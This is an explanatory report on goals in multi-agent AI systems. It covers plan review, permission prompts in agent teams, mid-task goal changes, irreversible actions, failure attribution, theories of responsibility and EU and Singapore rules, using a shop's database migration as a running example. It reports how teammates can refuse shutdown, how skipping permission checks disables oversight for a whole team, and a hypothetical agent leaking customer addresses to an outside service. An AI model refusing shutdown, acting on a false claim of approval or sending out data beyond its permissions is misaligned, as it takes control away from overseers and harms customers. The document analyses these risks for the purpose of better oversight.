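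Agents that hold a goal jointly may leave neither a plan nor a complete record. Yan and colleagues propose that each agent in such a system report what it knows and what it intends to do next in a standard format. With four agents, the manager could compare their short reports and see that one agent is still working from an old goal. The agents' messages to each other may be less helpful. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility that agents that communicate only among themselves will gradually adapt their language until people can't follow it.

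### What happened when people edited plans

A readable plan helps only if people can find and fix its mistakes. He and colleagues tested whether 13 volunteers from an industry research lab, most of whom used language models constantly, could do this. Each volunteer received eight questions, each with a plan that could contain errors, and had to repair the plan, run it and submit an answer. The questions included the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books and the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players.

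The plan appeared as a diagram, with a box for each step and arrows showing which results that step needed. For four of the questions, the volunteers could give written feedback on the whole plan or edit the boxes and arrows by hand. For the other four, they could also give feedback on a selected part of the plan, or merge and split steps, with a language model's help if they wanted it.

He and colleagues expected the extra tools to produce better plans, but the volunteers answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the basic tools and 63.5% with the advanced ones. The difference is four answers out of 52, which could easily be due to chance. The volunteers found merging and splitting less tiring than editing by hand, but this evidently didn't help them tell whether the edited plan was right.

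Ten of the 13 volunteers reviewed the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and edited it based on what failed. The researchers noticed that volunteers checked intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted answers that looked plausible, apparently because they were tired. The researchers did not count how often this happened. It is a worrying sign for longer jobs like the shop's migration, which takes most of a week, because these sessions lasted less than three hours.

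Some volunteers avoided giving feedback on the whole plan because they feared the model would ruin the parts that worked. One compared it to "rolling a dice". In a separate experiment without volunteers, He and colleagues created 1,150 test cases by breaking 200 correct plans in known ways, then gave a model written instructions for repairing each one. For every type of repair, whole-plan feedback left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average.

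Feedback on the whole plan also worked better. On the arithmetic problems, 84.0% of the plans repaired this way gave the right answer, compared with 54.5% when the model saw only the selected part. The gap was especially wide when a step was missing (86.0% compared with 12.8%). A model that can't see the rest of the plan has trouble connecting a new step to it. When only the wording of a step was wrong, feedback on the selected part did slightly better. So if the shop's plan never compares the old and new databases, the manager should give feedback on the whole plan, but feedback on one step is enough to correct a date.

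The instructions in this experiment were precise and always correct, but a tired manager's instructions may not be. He and colleagues recommend showing people a preview of each change and automatically warning them about steps that nothing connects to.

### Approving plans and approving actions

In Claude Code's agent teams, a user can make a teammate plan before it edits anything, but nobody else has to review the plan. The user switches the lead into plan mode and then asks for the teammate, which can read files but not change them until it has finished its plan and sent the lead a request for approval. According to Anthropic, the software grants this request automatically. The lead doesn't assess the plan first, and the user sees no extra prompt. A user who wants to judge the plan has to open the teammate's transcript and message the teammate.

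Individual actions get more scrutiny. When a teammate needs permission to edit a file or run a command, the prompt appears in the lead's session, and the user has to answer it. These prompts protect constraints better than they protect the goal. A prompt can show the manager that a teammate is about to upload addresses to an outside service, but no prompt appears if the teammate plans to skip the 90 foreign addresses, because leaving work undone requires no permission.

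The protection also depends on settings. Teammates start in the lead's permission mode, with one exception, so a user who tells the lead to skip permission checks turns them off for the whole team. A teammate's plan and actions can then go ahead without a person seeing either.

Claude Code also doesn't let one agent answer a permission prompt on the user's behalf. When one agent sends another a message, the software tells the recipient that the message came from another Claude session and not from the user. If the user denies an agent an action, it can't get around the refusal by passing the action to another agent. Auto mode uses a classifier to reduce the number of prompts, and this classifier treats a claim such as "the user has approved this" as untrusted.

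Suppose the shop's lead agent wrongly concludes that the manager has agreed to use the outside correction service, and tells the address worker so. Without this rule, the worker agent could take the lead's word as permission. The rule requires it to get the manager's own approval before uploading anything.

However, a manager who sees 1,200 prompts, one for each malformed address, will probably stop reading them. Reid and colleagues describe this as *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a system too much because it is usually right. They also say that people who only supervise a task can lose the skill to judge it. Anthropic suggests approving common operations in advance, and Microsoft lets developers choose which tools pause the work for human review. The shop could let its agents read and copy records freely but require approval before they merge customers or delete anything.

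### Changing the goal halfway

When the manager decides on Wednesday to delete the inactive customers' records instead of moving them, the old goal is still in the planner's compacted summary, the workers' briefs and the tasks waiting to start. Editing the stored goal doesn't update them.

How fast the correction spreads depends on the product. In Claude Code's agent teams, teammates don't see the manager's conversation with the lead, and no single message reaches everyone, so the manager or the lead has to write to each teammate separately.

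Stopping the team can also take time. If the lead asks a teammate to shut down, the teammate finishes its current request or tool call first, and it can refuse and explain why. The user can intervene more directly by opening a teammate's transcript and interrupting its turn, or by stopping the teammate from the list of agents. In Codex, the command for pausing a goal takes effect only after the current turn, according to a guide on DEV Community. If that turn is copying a batch of 1,000 records, the agent may finish copying the whole batch after the manager has typed "pause".

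An agent still following the old plan can also deliver work late. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose user asks it, partway through, to leave a program's interface unchanged. The runtime replaces the plan, but output from the old one may still be waiting for delivery. Zhang's rule is that the old run must lose its *authority*, the permission for its output to change anything, while the new run keeps any earlier work that is still valid. Numbering the versions of the shop's goal would let the workspace reject late status reports. To follow Zhang's rule fully, the new database would also have to reject late copies of records.

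An agent that receives the correction still has to act on it. Zou and colleagues interrupted single agents working on websites, usually 60% of the way through the task. Most of the agents that succeeded did so within about ten actions of the interruption, and further actions helped little. If one of the shop's agents is still copying inactive customers long after the manager's message, replacing it with a new agent that has a corrected brief may work better than waiting. The shop's change is also harder than the ones in this experiment, because none of those made earlier work wrong.

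### Work that can't be undone

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent orders materials for the larger number, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states. The managers can correct the forecast quickly once they notice the error, but by then the company has committed millions in contracts that the correction doesn't cancel.

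*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes by how far people can reverse them. The table applies these classes to the shop.

| Class | Example in the shop | If the goal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (changes nothing) | Reading the postcode table | Nothing needs undoing |
| Reversible | Copying a record to the new system | Delete the copy |
| Compensable | Emailing customers that their accounts have moved | Send a correction |
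| Irreversible | Deleting an original record that has no backup | The record is gone |

When an agent changes course, it may have to make amends for earlier actions, and it loses the value of any finished work it discards. A better model can't remove the need to make amends, because it can't unsend an email, but it can avoid discarding more work than necessary. Zhai and colleagues' method keeps everything before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new goal. It then reverses or makes amends for everything after that point, where possible, and plans again.

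In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as arranging travel, this method produced results about as good as starting over, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps.

The method suits one agent whose steps build on each other, but suits a team less well. Suppose a worker emailed some inactive customers on Tuesday morning, and the team has copied 20,000 records since. The method would delete all 20,000 copies, although most belong to active customers. If nobody had sent any emails, it would find no conflict and leave the inactive customers' copies in the new system, unless the new plan removed them. The shop would do better to have a program find the inactive customers among the copied records and delete only those copies.

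Zhai and colleagues also recommend leaving irreversible steps until late in a job. The manager now wants the agents to delete the inactive customers' original records, and they can't undo that without a backup. The manager has already changed the goal once this week, so the agents should delete the records last, after the manager has approved the list of names.

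## Who answers when the system pursues the wrong goal?

Suppose the shop's manager discovers that an address worker has sent 1,200 customers' details to an outside correction service. The planner had left the data ban out of the worker's brief, the head of IT had never set up the promised firewall, and the customers are complaining to the shop. Three separate questions have different answers here: what caused the leak, who had the duty to prevent it, and who must now explain it or pay for it.

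### Finding the step that went wrong

Researchers call the search for the faulty agent and step *failure attribution*. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Who&When from the records of 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 came from teams that a program had assembled, each for a single question, and 58 came from Magentic-One, Microsoft's system with two ledgers.

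The researchers looked for the *decisive error* in each run. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned failure into success:

$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{ and }\ Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

Here $\tau$ is the original run, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the same run with agent $i$'s action at step $t$ corrected. $Z$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

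In the shop, the planner wrote the faulty brief at step 12 and the worker uploaded the addresses at step 40. Correcting either step would have prevented the leak, so the rule picks the earlier one, which is the planner's. The planner's step is a sensible place to start repairs but a poor guide to blame, since an early error may be less serious than a later one. The definition also assumes that all later actions are correct, so taken literally it could pick a harmless slip at step 3, because a run with that slip and everything after it corrected would succeed.

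Zhang and colleagues' three experts instead looked for the most serious mistakes, which took judgment. They spent 84 hours on the 184 records, were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

The researchers then had GPT-4o try three ways of finding the errors. The table gives average scores across the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

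| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole record helped the model compare the agents, but the model found the right step less often than it would have by guessing. On records of more than 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. The methods were more useful for spotting patterns. Each correctly identified the browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often in Magentic-One, which could help a developer decide what to fix.

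Scores have since improved, but models that read one step at a time still miss the exact step about three times in four. *DeFA* (2026), published in October, reports that this method found the right agent in 41% to 47% of the same records and the right step in 22% to 27%, depending on the model. In about 60% of records, the model came within three steps of the error. *DeFA* pools all 184 records. When the 2025 results are pooled the same way, the model found the right step in 13% of records without being given the correct answer and in 20% with it.

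A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids disputes about the cause by creating the failures deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers planted an error in each successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes. But a planted error is simpler than the shop's leak, which involved a planner, a worker and a missing firewall. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to such cases by combining several judgments about each failure and rating the model's explanation.

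None of these methods would find the missing firewall, because they search a record of what the agents did, and the head of IT's omission isn't in that record.

### Too many people, or nobody at all

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejects blaming whoever is at the top, because that overlooks subordinates whose choices mattered, and blaming everybody equally, because that ignores the differences between them.

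Thompson instead holds each person responsible if their action or omission contributed to the result and neither ignorance nor compulsion excuses it. Ignorance is no excuse if they should have known better. The shop's head of IT meets both conditions, because a firewall would have stopped the upload and setting it up was part of the job. The manager's responsibility is less clear, because the manager could have read the worker's brief but may have reasonably relied on the firewall, much as each agent in a team may assume that another will object.

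In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias describes a problem where there may be nobody to blame, rather than too many candidates as in Thompson's problem. People normally answer for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. When a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its maker and operator may both have too little control over a particular action to deserve blame for it.

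The gap looks narrower if control includes the limits that people set beforehand. Nobody at the shop could have predicted that this worker would choose this correction service at step 40. But the head of IT could have predicted that some agent would eventually try to send data out, and could have blocked all such attempts with one rule. A gap remains for harms that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, but the shop can still decide in advance who will explain what happened and who will pay.

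### Recording who delegated what

Both of Thompson's tests require evidence of what each person and agent did and knew, which ordinary logs often lack. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A gives a task to agent B, and B calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A set the task. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) adds that a log can record every action correctly and still not show which actions belonged to the same delegation.

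Roitman recommends keeping a record each time one agent calls another. The record would include both agents' identities, the task, the permission used, the time, the outcome and a reference to the task that led to the call. An investigator could follow these references from the shop's upload back to the manager's request. *Auditable Agents* proposes measuring the share of actions that can be traced this way. A system could score 99% and still lack a complete chain for the upload, so the shop should require one for any action that sends data out.

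A record is also more convincing if nobody can forge it. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, handles a single delegation well. But according to *AI Identity* (April 2026), no protocol can prove which person authorised a particular action at the third or fourth step of a chain. In the shop, the manager instructs the planner, which instructs a subplanner, which instructs the worker, so current protocols can't prove who authorised the upload.

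Two proposed remedies were not yet in production use. One requires each handoff to narrow the permissions. The other has both parties sign each delegation, which would extend the idea of a signed goal to every handoff. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a credential that names the person who owns the agent and expires at a set time, such as one that permits trading up to $50,000 between two dates. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) also includes limits on the length of the chain, as well as delegations that several people must approve.

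Even with perfect records, a user can't be expected to audit every agent in a long chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. An agent has no money, so it can accept liability only if a company has agreed to pay on its behalf. Stopping to ask would have helped the shop if the firebreak had come before the upload.

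*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) goes further and calculates each agent's share of responsibility. If $\alpha_j$ is the fraction of the decision passed to agent $j$, then an agent in the middle of the chain has the share

$$w_j = (\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_j)(1 - \alpha_{j+1})$$

and the last of $k$ agents has $\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_k$. Suppose the planner passes 80% of a decision to the subplanner, which passes half of that to the worker. The subplanner and the worker then have 0.4 each.

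The paper includes a proof that the shares add up to one, but here they add up to 0.8. The proof contains an error, and the true total is $\alpha_1$. The formula leaves out the $1 - \alpha_1$ share kept by the planner, the agent that started the chain. Adding that share brings the total to one.

Blame doesn't have to be divided into shares the way a bill does. If the manager and the head of IT both had a duty to check where data could go, each can be fully at fault even though the other failed too.

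### A verdict that no checker reached

Some results don't come from any one agent's decision. Suppose the shop has three checkers vote on whether all the records match and whether the data stayed on the company's servers. The job is done only if both are true.

| Checker | All records match | No data leaked | Job done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
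| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each statement wins two votes to one, so a program that counts votes on the statements reports that the job is done, but two of the three checkers judge that it isn't. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts where several judges decide one case.

A cleverer voting rule would not remove the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet all of these conditions when the statements are connected in this way:

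- It works for every consistent combination of individual judgments.
- It counts all members equally.
- It decides each statement only by the votes on that statement, and treats every statement alike.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of verdicts.

The table proves this for three checkers. "All records match", "no data leaked" and "the job is not done" each have two votes, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them, because that means concluding that some records don't match, that data leaked and that the job is done.

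The shop therefore has to give up one of the conditions, and which one it gives up can determine the verdict. Counting votes on the two statements gives "done", and counting votes on the conclusion gives "not done".

The system can even reach a verdict that every checker rejects. Suppose the checkers also vote on whether the team met Friday's deadline, and each checker rejects a different one of the three statements. Each statement still passes by two votes to one, but all three checkers judge that the job isn't done. If the system reports that it is done, that verdict comes from their votes combined with a rule that somebody at the shop chose.

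In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right, partly because its judgments can differ from its members' in this way. They add that a group can bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A company can meet these conditions through its procedures for gathering evidence and making decisions. Holding it responsible matters most when every member has a good excuse, because otherwise nobody would answer for the harm. Critics worry that members could use the group to avoid blame, but List and Pettit hold that the group's responsibility adds to its members' and doesn't replace it.

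Three checkers and a vote-counting program don't meet these conditions well. The program can't detect that its verdict conflicts with the checkers' conclusions, and the checkers can't change how it counts. The shop can do both, so it is the better candidate for group responsibility.

The shop should also let any single checker block completion when it detects a leak, rather than relying on a majority vote. If three checkers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 2.8% of leaks. A single-checker veto cuts this to 0.1%, but raises a false alarm in 27% of clean runs. Copies of one model would miss more leaks than this because they tend to make the same mistakes. The veto is still worth having because a person can investigate a false alarm, but can't undo the leak of a customer's address.

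### Duties under current rules

The EU's AI Act divides duties mainly between the *provider*, which develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents aren't a separate category, because existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them.

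Most of the relevant duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring. The shop's migration is probably not one of them. But suppose the shop later has the same agents screen job applicants. The duties would then fall on three parties:

- **The model maker** must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Makers of the most powerful models must also manage risks from their use in agents.
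- **The system builder** is normally the provider. It states the system's intended purpose, decides whether the system is high-risk and meets the requirements if it is.
- **The deploying organisation** must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

According to the amended law on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The shop would therefore take on the builder's duties if the builder had never intended its agents for hiring. The original builder would have to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one.

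The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The shop couldn't escape these duties by splitting the screening among several agents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, components that jointly influence a decision count as one system, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*. Another law firm, Freshfields, notes a narrow exception for separable parts that do only procedural or preparatory work. The draft guidelines are not binding.

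Treating the agents as one system settles which company has the duties, but not how to trace a decision inside the system. Article 25 covers companies and people who modify a system, but does not address an agent that creates another agent or gives it a new task. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on that article in May, and calls its views on regulating agents "only preliminary". Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight should shift to the layer that coordinates the agents, where new risks of misalignment arise.

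Goal drift adds another uncertainty, because a provider has to tell expected adaptation from a *substantial modification*, which can bring new duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agent systems can't currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace their drift.

Singapore's approach is voluntary but applies more widely. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the country's technology and media regulator, addresses any organisation that deploys agents, so it would cover the shop's migration. Under the framework, these organisations and the people who oversee the agents remain accountable for what the agents do. It distinguishes model developers, platform providers, system builders, tool suppliers, deployers and users, and advises deployers to clarify in contracts how outside parties share the obligations.

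IMDA suggests that within an organisation, leaders set the goals and permitted uses, product teams build and test the agents, security teams set the safeguards, and users report problems. This division of duties addresses the problem of many hands before anything goes wrong. If the shop had followed it, a named person would have had to confirm that the firewall was running before the agents started.

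IMDA is more explicit than the AI Act about agents that delegate. It advises that permissions generally not be transferable, that an agent have no more authority than the person it acts for, and that organisations record these delegations. It acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty with agents that create sub-agents. But it lets an organisation tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent instead of a person. An investigator could then trace the shop's upload to the planner and still need another record to find the responsible human. The framework doesn't specify how to divide responsibility along such a chain.

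Neither text settles what the shop owes its customers. If personal data leaks in the EU, Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation. If several companies are responsible for the same damage, a customer can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then recover the others' shares. A company escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

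The customers therefore don't need to find the faulty agent, and a company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming one. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The shop would still need its delegation records to show how much of the bill the agents' supplier should pay.
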